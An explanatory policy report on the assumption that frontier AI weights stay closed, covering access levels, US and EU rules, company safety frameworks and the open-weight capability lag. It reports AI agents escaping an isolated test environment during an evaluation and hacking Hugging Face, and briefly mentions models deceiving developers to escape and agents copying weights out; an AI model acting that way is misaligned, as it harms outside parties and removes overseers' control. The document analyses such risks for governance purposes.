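# The premise that frontier AI model weights stay closed and under their developers' control

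## What does it mean for a developer to control a model's weights?

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. A developer sets them by training the model, which means running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting each number slightly until the outputs are good enough. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs.

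Governments and AI companies have written rules for models that might help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Many of these rules require the developer to test the model, guard it, watch for misuse, and stop offering it if something goes wrong. A developer can carry out most of those duties only while it controls the weights, and governments and companies have largely assumed that it does.

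Having the weights is close to having the model. Running it takes two more things, a program that passes an input through the numbers in the right order and a computer with enough memory to hold them. The memory needed for the weights follows from a short formula:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 8 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The computer also needs some working memory to run it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found in *Beyond the Binary* that some of the ten most downloaded text models on one popular site had about 400 times as many parameters as others. The largest models need specialised machines, but people can rent these from a cloud company.

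Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights takes only a file transfer. The copy works exactly as well as the original, and the original stays where it was.

### From closed to open

There are several steps between open and closed models. The table below follows the ones that Bengio and colleagues set out, with their examples. It adds vetted download, a form of the "conditionally gated" release that Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places between open and closed.

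| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Who has a copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed (Google's Flamingo) | Nothing | The developer |
| Hosted access (Midjourney v7) | Use the model through one app or website | The developer |
| Programming interface, or API (Anthropic's Claude 4) | Send requests from their own software | The developer |
| Fine-tuning access (OpenAI's GPT-5) | Adapt the model to their needs through the developer's service | The developer |
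| Vetted download | Download the weights once the developer has approved them | The developer and the approved recipients |
| Open-weight (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Download, run and change the model | Anyone |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use (BLOOM, from the BigScience project) | Also study how the developer trained it | Anyone |
| Fully open source | The same, without limits on use | Anyone |

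Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, which changes its behaviour at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. A customer with fine-tuning access supplies the examples, but the developer runs the training on its own computers, so the weights stay there.

Vetted download, where approved recipients can download the weights, is hard to classify. Zhang draws the important line where weights become available to the public, and by that test a vetted release is still closed. But the developer no longer holds the only copies. It knows who received the weights and may have a contract with each recipient, and it depends on all of them to keep their copies secure.

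"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", although journalists and companies often use the two loosely. In software, it means that anyone may inspect, change and redistribute the code. Most developers of "open" AI models publish the weights but withhold the training data or code, so outsiders can't rebuild the model from scratch. Bengio and colleagues don't count Meta's Llama models as open source, both for this reason and because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions to them.

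The difference matters less for control than it might seem, because someone who has the weights can run and fine-tune the model without the training data. Licence terms add little protection against people prepared to ignore them. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited it.

### What sole possession allows

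A developer that has the only copies of a model's weights can choose who uses the model. It can ask for identification, sell only to businesses, or refuse everyone. Zhang notes that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from public release because of cybersecurity concerns.

The developer can also record and screen every request to a closed model, because the requests pass through computers it runs or rents. In 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic was able to discover this use partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees.

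The developer of a closed model can correct a fault for all users at once, since they all depend on the same hosted model. If the fault is bad enough, the developer can withdraw the model. The developer can also cut off one customer or shut down the whole service.

These powers also help regulators, because an order to stop a model works only if the recipient can stop it. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes two bills that rely directly on this ability and would do little about a copy on someone else's computer. The Frontier Act, from US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the government suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or fully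 shut down their systems.

Sole possession makes all this possible but does not guarantee it. A developer may screen its users badly or not at all, and some users get around the screening with cleverly worded requests.

A developer can control a model's weights without controlling what the model does. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026, AI agents running on its own models escaped an isolated test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, the platform where many developers publish open-weight models. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer asking about its own data, and found evidence three days later that its own agents were responsible. No source reports that any weights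 left OpenAI. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says the company quarantined the weights of the internal research model that had driven the attack.

The Center for AI Safety wrote that the models had "escaped", which is a fair description of the agents' actions, since their commands reached other people's machines. But as far as anyone has reported, the weights that produced those commands stayed with OpenAI. A developer can therefore keep its weights secure and still lose control of a model's behaviour for more than a week. Conversely, a model whose weights are on thousands of private computers may behave exactly as its developer intended.

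The two kinds of control affect each other. OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the model afterwards because it held the weights. A developer that fails to control its agents' behaviour might also lose control of the weights, if agents with high-level access to its network copied them out. OpenAI seems to take that possibility seriously, since its list of remedies includes further controls on access to model weights.

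### Why publication only goes one way

A developer that has published a model has no equivalent of OpenAI's quarantine. Open-weight models come with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still use it and post it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and companies that built products on the old version inherit its flaws.

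A developer can't take back weights it has published, but one that keeps them private this year can still publish them next year, when it knows more about the model or when the people who would have to defend against misuse have had time to prepare.

This would matter less if developers could show before release that a model was harmless. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If he is right, publishing a very capable model always means accepting a risk that nobody has been able to rule out, and the decision cannot be reversed.

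That doesn't settle whether to publish, because waiting has drawbacks too. Bengio and colleagues note that people use published weights to adapt models to minority languages, check them for flaws, and run them on their own devices so that sensitive data stays there. The permanence that worries regulators can also lead users to prefer an open-weight model, since a supplier can't take back a model they have already downloaded.

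Critics of closed models can cite the Hugging Face break-in as their own example. CBS News reports that safety filters on advanced closed models misclassified the company's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. In a letter that July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that open-weight models broaden defensive capability. Days later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputed that open-weight models make safeguards easier to develop and said the opposite was at least as likely.

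### The premise and its four parts

Stated exactly, the premise is that the weights of dangerous frontier models stay closed and in the hands of developers who can be held to account under rules. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability any model has reached at the time. The premise combines four claims. *Non-publication* means that nobody releases the weights. *Custody* means that nobody steals them. *Accountability* means that rules can be enforced against the developer that holds them. *No substitute* means that people can't get the same capability elsewhere.

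Each of the four can fail while the other three hold. The cases that follow are invented.

Suppose a company in a country with a strict AI law trains a model that is better at hacking than any other, and its board decides to post the weights online. Only one part of control, non-publication, has failed. Nobody stole the weights, the regulator knows which company is responsible, and no other model had the same ability until that day. The regulator may be able to fine the company or forbid its next release, but it can't take back the weights that were posted.

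Now suppose that the company keeps the weights private, but an employee copies them for a foreign intelligence service, which runs the model in secret. This is a failure of custody. The company has published nothing, it still answers to its regulator, and nobody has built a comparable model. The company might keep screening its own customers for years without learning that someone else is using the same model with no screening.

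A developer can escape accountability even if nobody copies its model's weights. For example, a developer in a country with no AI law could build the most dangerous model of its time, guard the weights well, use the model only in-house and ignore letters from foreign regulators. It would be able to monitor the model's use or shut the model down at any time, but no rule would require it to do either.

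In the fourth case, a law-abiding company keeps the frontier model's weights private. Elsewhere, a small group takes an older published model, one too weak to have worried anybody, fine-tunes it on specialist material and connects it to other software. The resulting system matches the frontier model in the one dangerous skill the regulator had in mind. Nobody has published, stolen or hidden the frontier model, but there is now a substitute for it.

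Non-publication, custody and accountability concern a particular set of weights and whoever holds it, while this last part concerns whether the capability is available elsewhere. People fear the capability, and locking up one set of weights keeps it scarce only if there is no other way to get it. One event may also cause several parts to fail at once. If a developer beyond the reach of a rule publishes a model as capable as the ones the rule covers, non-publication and accountability fail for the new model, and the regulated models have a substitute.

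It is dangerous for rule-makers to leave the premise unstated, because nobody is then responsible for checking it, and a developer can keep meeting every duty after those duties have stopped protecting anyone. Zhang finds a similar weakness in pre-release risk assessments, which routinely leave their assumptions about likely attackers implicit, making the results hard for others to interpret or compare.

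## Which AI rules and company policies depend on the premise?

Laws rarely state the premise, but their wording often implies it. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to explain how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft and tampering. Legislators probably added "unreleased" because they had considered developers who release their weights and so have nothing left to protect.

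SB 53 also contains duties that a developer can carry out just as well when it publishes its weights. Most AI laws mix duties that depend on closed weights with duties that don't, so it makes more sense to assess each duty than each law. For example, a developer can test a model before release whether or not it plans to publish the weights, and a regulator can enforce that duty as long as it can reach the developer. But the developer can withdraw the model a year later only if no one else has a copy.

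### Guarding the weights

Most of SB 53's duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a frontier model and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, such a company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The framework must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased weights.

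The act doesn't define "unreleased", but the word most naturally covers a model that customers use through an API, since the company has released a service and kept the weights. The act also doesn't set a standard of protection. A developer describes its own practices and must follow them, so one that promises little may find it easy to comply.

An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, was more demanding. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to have reasonable protections against unauthorised access in place before it started training a model. The protections would have had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled and well-funded attackers who try many routes into an organisation.

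The federal government issued the most exact security rules. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most advanced closed models. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lists the conditions for foreign data centres that wanted to store such weights. Operators had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. They also had to work out the rate at which each connection to the weights sent out data in legitimate use, and cap the flow at that rate. If the capped rate would still let someone extract the weights in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API.

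That limit is very low. The weights of a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up a trillion bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the stricter treatment would begin at roughly 63,000 bytes per second, far slower than a typical home internet connection. The officials who wrote this seem to have had in mind a thief who copies the weights out slowly.

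Yet the same guidelines end with an exemption for "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". An operator could spend months limiting how much data leaves, and the model's owner could then legally post all the weights online. The exemption has some logic, because an owner can test a model before deciding to publish it, which a thief does not do. But it means the protection lasts only as long as the owner wants to keep the model private.

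The EU has a similar arrangement. Article 55 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, those at the frontier) to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, appeared in July 2025. Signatories commit to keeping up these protections until they make the weights publicly available or securely delete them.

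When a developer publishes a model's weights, its duties to secure them end or no longer serve a purpose. After a theft, the developer must still guard its own copies, which might prevent a second theft but doesn't limit what the first thief can do with the stolen weights.

### Reporting a theft

A developer that has lost control of its weights can still warn the government, which may be able to trace the copy or alert likely targets. Reporting the loss is one of the few duties designed for this situation, and California's two texts treat it very differently.

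California's SB 1047 would have required developers to report certain incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them or having good reason to believe they had occurred. These included the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of a model's weights, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon.

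SB 53 requires reporting in narrower circumstances. In AGORA's copy of the act, unauthorised access to or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer then has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services.

The previous section imagined an employee who copies a model for a foreign intelligence service. SB 1047 would have required the company to report the theft within three days of discovering it, as long as the theft had demonstrably raised the risk of harm. Under SB 53, the company could wait until the stolen model had contributed to somebody's injury, and it might never find out that this had happened. SB 53 also requires companies to alert the authorities within 24 hours to an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only for critical safety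 incidents, which don't include a theft that has hurt nobody.

Other provisions partly fill this gap, but they don't create a general duty to report a theft. A stolen model that caused a billion dollars of damage would count under another part of the definition, even if nobody was injured. A model that deceived its developer in order to escape might also count, if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers must also comply with their own frameworks, so a developer whose framework promised to report every theft would have to do so.

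The injury requirement seems to have little benefit, because SB 1047's test of increased risk would also have spared the state from reports of trivial break-ins.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had almost the same list of weight-related incidents as SB 1047 and the same 72-hour reporting deadline. The governor then negotiated amendments that moved the act towards SB 53. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including exfiltration of the weights, within five days.

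A developer that deliberately publishes its weights has no theft to report under any of these texts. It may still have to report harm that others later do with the model, if it learns of that harm. A company that hosts a model can look for such harm in its own logs, while the publisher of an open-weight model will probably depend on the police or the press to learn of it.

### Stopping a model that others have copied

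SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a "covered model" (the bill's term for a frontier model), to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Their safety protocols would also have had to describe when they would do so.

Anyone who drafts such a clause has to decide which copies of the model it covers. If a full shutdown means stopping every copy, a developer can't promise one and also publish its weights, and a developer whose weights are stolen breaks the law because of the theft. If it means stopping only the developer's own copies, the copies most likely to have lost their safeguards can keep running.

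The California Legislature chose the narrower meaning through two definitions. A "covered model derivative" included even an unmodified copy of the model. A full shutdown meant ending the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or derivative "controlled by a developer". A copy on a stranger's computer would therefore have been a derivative, but the developer wouldn't have controlled it or needed to be able to stop it. The same phrase limited the duties to secure derivatives and to report incidents affecting them.

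The bill's clauses about release do not contain the phrase. A developer could not make a model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or any derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer's testing procedure had to account for later modifications, which the bill defined to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". The developer would therefore have had to assess, before release, what the model could do once someone had trained it not to refuse.

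Legislators had thus asked developers to deal with outside copies at the only point when they still could. Open-weight developers can fairly object that this requires them to predict what thousands of strangers will do. If David Krueger is right that tests can't show a system to be safe, these developers also could never be certain that they had met the standard. The bill's supporters could reply that it asked for reasonable care rather than certainty, and that nobody else can take that care.

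SB 1047 included a second off switch that didn't depend on the developer. The bill would have required companies that operate large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models. They would also have had to identify such customers and record their IP addresses. In principle, this switch would work even on a stolen or downloaded copy, because someone who has the weights still needs a computer to run them.

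In practice the duty would have reached few of them. It applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, the bill's threshold for a covered model. Running a finished model takes far less computing power, so a customer who rented a few machines to run a stolen copy would have stayed below the limit, as would anyone with suitable hardware of their own.

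California dropped the mandatory shutdown switch in its next bill, SB 53. A 2025 draft would only have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. The framework and transparency duties that became law don't include that disclosure.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the model is only hosted, the provider can meet any of these requests by switching off the service in Europe. If the provider has published the weights, it can take down its own download page, but this restricts availability only a little. The act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure aimed at having it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled, which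 is impractical for a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

Regulators can still punish a developer after its weights have spread, if they can reach it. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for a later one. If the computation cost $100 million, the first penalty would have been at most $10 million. The prospect of such a fine might at least make a developer more careful before publishing weights.

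### Testing and disclosure

Duties that a developer performs before release depend much less on the premise. SB 53 requires a transparency report whenever a developer "deploys" a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. According to AGORA, deploying includes making the model available to others for "modification" or "copying", so the requirement covers an open-weight release as well as an API. The report must state the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

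A developer that publishes its weights can meet all of these requirements. People who download the model may find the information more useful than API customers would, since they have to decide for themselves which safeguards to add. Such a developer can also comply with SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These duties depend almost entirely on someone being able to make the developer write the report and answer for its contents.

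They lose some of their value for open-weight models, though, because SB 53 lets a developer publish the report "concurrently with" the model. If an outside expert then finds a dangerous gap in the tests, the developer of a hosted model can add a filter the next day. A developer that has released the weights can't add one to the copies people have already downloaded.

A developer may judge a hosted model's risk acceptable because of the filters and monitoring around it, and may say so accurately in its report. If someone steals the model, they get it without these safeguards, so the report's assessment doesn't apply to the stolen copy. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to reassess the model without the safeguards, because a theft is neither a new deployment nor a modification by the developer.

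Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. Publishing a model's weights doesn't affect this duty, because it concerns the company's use of its own copy. The duty can also cover a model that the company has never released, which matters for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

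The main federal programme for pre-release testing covers only closed models, which is odd because such testing works for open models too. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for major developers to voluntarily submit new models for government review 30 days before release. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP report, says that the review will apply only to models that their developers tightly control, probably to help the United States compete with China. People familiar with a White House meeting on August 4 gave a similar account in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The White House finalised the framework that month without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so the precise terms are hard to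 judge from outside.

The case for an early look is stronger for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because publication can't be undone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for mandatory reviews of both. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that a voluntary scheme for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. The administration has a practical reason not to expect Chinese companies to take part, since a voluntary American programme has little influence over a developer in Beijing. But that reason doesn't apply to an American company that plans to publish its weights.

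### Company safety frameworks

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which began as voluntary promises. In most of these frameworks, the company names a capability threshold, such as the point at which a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, and commits to stronger protection for any model that reaches it. That protection consists of security to prevent theft of the weights and safeguards to prevent customers from misusing the model.

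When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it put the model under a stricter tier of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a precaution, with extra measures against the theft of weights and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework pairs its capability levels with recommended security levels. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability.

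These company commitments depend on the premise more than the laws do. If a model's weights are stolen, the developer's safeguards, however good, no longer restrict whoever has the copy.

Meta, by contrast, was publishing its best models when it wrote its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. It could not rely on monitoring people who had downloaded the weights, so the framework's main commitments applied before release. Meta would hold back a model that reached its "high" risk level until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing one that reached "critical". This works for a developer that intends to publish, but safety then depends on making the right decision about release.

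### When somebody else's model is public

The duties so far concern a developer's own weights. The remaining part of the premise, that people can't get the same capability elsewhere, seldom appears in rules. The Diffusion Rule is the exception, since its definition of what it controlled referred to the best published model.

The rule created an export category for model weights, 4E091, and required a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies from certain allied countries. It initially covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), the controls exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, even if the closed model was above the 10^26 threshold.

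"Less powerful" had a technical meaning. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the rule measured power by the number of operations used in training. The effective threshold was therefore

control threshold = the larger of 10^26 operations and the training operations of the largest published model

Suppose the largest published model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train. A closed model trained with 5 × 10^26 would have needed a licence, but one trained with 2 × 10^26 would not. If a developer anywhere in the world had then published a model trained with 6 × 10^26, the 5 × 10^26 model would no longer have needed a licence either, without any decision by its owner or the government. *The Parting Blow*, a commentary by another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, describes the scale as floating upwards with published models.

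Refusing to export a model does not improve safety when the foreign buyer can download a better one. But the number of training operations is a poor measure of a model's capability. A developer with more efficient methods might publish a model that matches the best closed ones using much less computation, and the closed models would stay under export controls even though a substitute was available. A wasteful developer could publish a mediocre model trained with a huge amount of computation, which would lift the controls on closed models more dangerous than anything the public had.

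The EU's Code of Practice has a comparable exemption that avoids this problem. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This test is closer to what matters, but someone still has to decide which capabilities to compare, and a model can be inferior at most tasks and still be the best at a dangerous one.

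*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the Diffusion Rule "largely symbolic", and says that every open-weight model would have escaped the rule automatically. WilmerHale says only that many would have, depending on their licences. The essay is right that an owner could have needed an export licence to send weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them to everyone. Still, "symbolic" seems too strong. The rule was meant to keep the most advanced closed weights from being exported to adversaries, and it would have added real security requirements for models whose owners wanted to keep them closed.

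The AI Diffusion Rule was dropped before either result could be seen. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security believed that no existing model met the criteria, and companies didn't have to comply until May 15. On May 13, the bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would be rescinded and that officials had been told not to enforce it. It cited the burden on companies and the damage to relations with other countries, but did not mention open weights.

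California's SB 1047 and SB 53 both exclude harm from information that people could have found elsewhere, but they define "elsewhere" differently. SB 1047 counted any source other than a covered model or its derivatives, so a developer could have pointed to a smaller open-weight model that gave the same answers. SB 53 counts only sources "other than a foundation model", a term for general-purpose models of any size. A developer can therefore excuse a dangerous answer that is also in a library book, but not one whose only other source is a rival's free model.

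So SB 53's duties stay the same when somebody publishes a comparable model, and they cover that model only if it meets the law's definition of a frontier model. Legislators wrote in the act's findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, taking into account the views of the open-source community among others. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a check of the premise, but the department only has to consider whether the definitions still describe the frontier. None of the laws requires anyone to assess whether a model behind the frontier that anyone can download has become capable enough to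 defeat the purpose of the rules.

### Duties and what they rely on

| Rule | Duty | Part of the premise relied on | If the weights are published or stolen, or a substitute appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Describe and follow security practices for unreleased weights | Non-publication, custody | Lapses on publication. After a theft, protects only the developer's own copies |
| SB 53 | Report the exfiltration of weights within 15 days | Accountability | Applies to a theft only once it has caused death or injury. Publication triggers no report |
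| SB 53 | Publish risk assessments before or at deployment | Accountability | Survives publication, but may come too late to change the release. After a theft, may describe safeguards the thief doesn't have |
| SB 53 | Summarise risks from internal use | Accountability | Survives, but covers only the developer's own use |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Non-publication, custody | Fails for every copy outside the developer's control |
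| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Test for later modifications and don't release if the risk is unreasonable | Accountability | Survives, because the developer acts before release. Does nothing about a stolen copy |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Report theft or inadvertent release within 72 hours | Accountability | Works as a warning after a theft |
| Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | Obtain a licence to export closed weights | All four parts | Ends on publication, and for closed models that took less computation to train than the largest published one |
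| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Accountability; for monitoring and filters, also non-publication and custody | Evaluation survives. Monitoring and filters fail for outside copies |
| EU AI Act | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model on request | Non-publication, custody, accountability | Can stop further distribution by the provider, but not the use of existing copies |
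| EU Code of Practice | Protect weights against theft | Non-publication, custody, no substitute | Ends on publication, or when a more capable model is public |
| US review programme (voluntary) | Submit closed models before release | Non-publication, accountability | Open-weight models are outside the programme from the start |
| Company frameworks | Monitor users and filter requests above a capability threshold | Non-publication, custody | Fails for anyone who runs their own copy |

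## How close to the frontier have published models come?

Most of the duties in the previous section protect very little if anyone can download a model as capable as the ones a law covers. Researchers judge how close that point is by estimating the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 fall between four and seven months, but they depend a good deal on which tests the researchers used and what they counted as a match.

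Many of the figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. On the May 2026 version of the scale, OpenAI's original GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126 and its GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

### The main releases

The table below pairs seven open-weight models with closed models of about the same ability. The pairings for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 use scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025, and those for gpt-oss and Kimi K2.6 use its May 2026 scores. Epoch recalculates the scale from time to time, so scores from the two editions can't be compared. The pairing for DeepSeek-R1 is looser. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its publications on the subject, describes R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth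 of the cost. The last pairing comes from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Open-weight model | Released | Closed model at a similar level | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI, May 2024) | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, updated (Google, September 2024) | 3 |
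| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | o1 (OpenAI, December 2024) | 1 to 2 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | o1-preview (OpenAI, September 2024) | 7 to 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | o3-mini (OpenAI, January 2025) | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, December 2025) | 6 |

Later open-weight models are far more capable than those in the older rows, but these rows show that the lag has never been very long in this period and that it varies a lot from one release to the next. A developer's choices can also account for part of the lag. For example, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5, which scores nine points higher and whose weights it did not publish.

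Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for safety testing because the model had become so much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, GLM-5.3 effectively tied with Kimi K3, then the leading open-weight model, on an index kept by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. By October, GLM-5.3's weights were public and Epoch ranked the model first among open-weight models on cybersecurity tasks. The leader in general ability is harder to name because the top position can change within weeks.

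### Working out a lag

The simplest calculation needs only a list of scores and release dates:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model with at least the same score

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 151.6 points, more than GPT-5 (150.0) or GPT-5.1 (149.7). The first closed model to reach 151.6 was Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google released on November 18, 2025, about five months before Kimi K2.6.

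That answer is less exact than it looks, because the scores are estimates. Epoch's uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which, read naively, allows anything from a lag of more than eight months to no lag. If the true score were at the bottom of that range, GPT-5 would already have matched it on August 7, 2025. If it were at the top, Kimi K2.6 would have been ahead of every closed model then on general release, the best of which, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7.

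The real uncertainty is smaller because the errors in different models' scores are partly shared. Kimi K2.6's interval extends 7.7 points above its score and 3.2 below, and Gemini 3 Pro's extends 7.9 above and 2.7 below. Most recent models in the table have similarly lopsided intervals. Epoch calculates all the scores together from one collection of benchmark results, so a quirk in that collection is likely to shift every strong model's score in the same direction. If both models' scores are three points too low, Gemini 3 Pro's lead is unchanged and the lag is still five months.

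To compare open-weight and closed models, Epoch builds many simulated datasets by drawing benchmark results at random from its full set, allowing repeats, and recalculates every model's score on each one. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of these datasets.

This test is generous, because Epoch would still say an open-weight model had plausibly caught up if it lost to a closed one in 94 out of 100 redraws. For January 1 to May 28, 2026, the generous test gives an average lag of four months. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average rose to six months. Both figures come from the same data, so readers may want to check which one is being quoted. A regulator who wants early warning that a capability may be public has reason to prefer the generous test, while the stricter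 one is better as a best guess.

Both averages include the waiting time between releases, which the five-month figure for Kimi K2.6 leaves out. For each day in the period, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds how long ago the best closed model was no better. If no stronger open-weight model had followed Kimi K2.6 by May 28, its score would have been the same, but Gemini 3 Pro would have been more than six months old by then. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops.

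From January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of about seven points. In 2026 the gap was eight points, with a 90 percent interval from 7 to 11. Epoch calls the 2026 lag slightly larger, and the data don't seem to support a stronger claim, since the 2026 average covers only five months and a handful of releases.

The gap in points provides a rough check on the four-month figure. The highest score rose by a little over nine points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At that rate, gaining eight points takes about seven months. This suggests that the stricter average of six months is closer to the typical lag of open-weight models, and that four months is closer to the lag they might have shown if noise in the scores happened to favour them.

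### The British study of hacking ability

A regulator can't learn much about a particular danger from a general index. For hacking, the most detailed evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first public analysis of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (released in April), each a candidate for the leading open-weight model when it came out.

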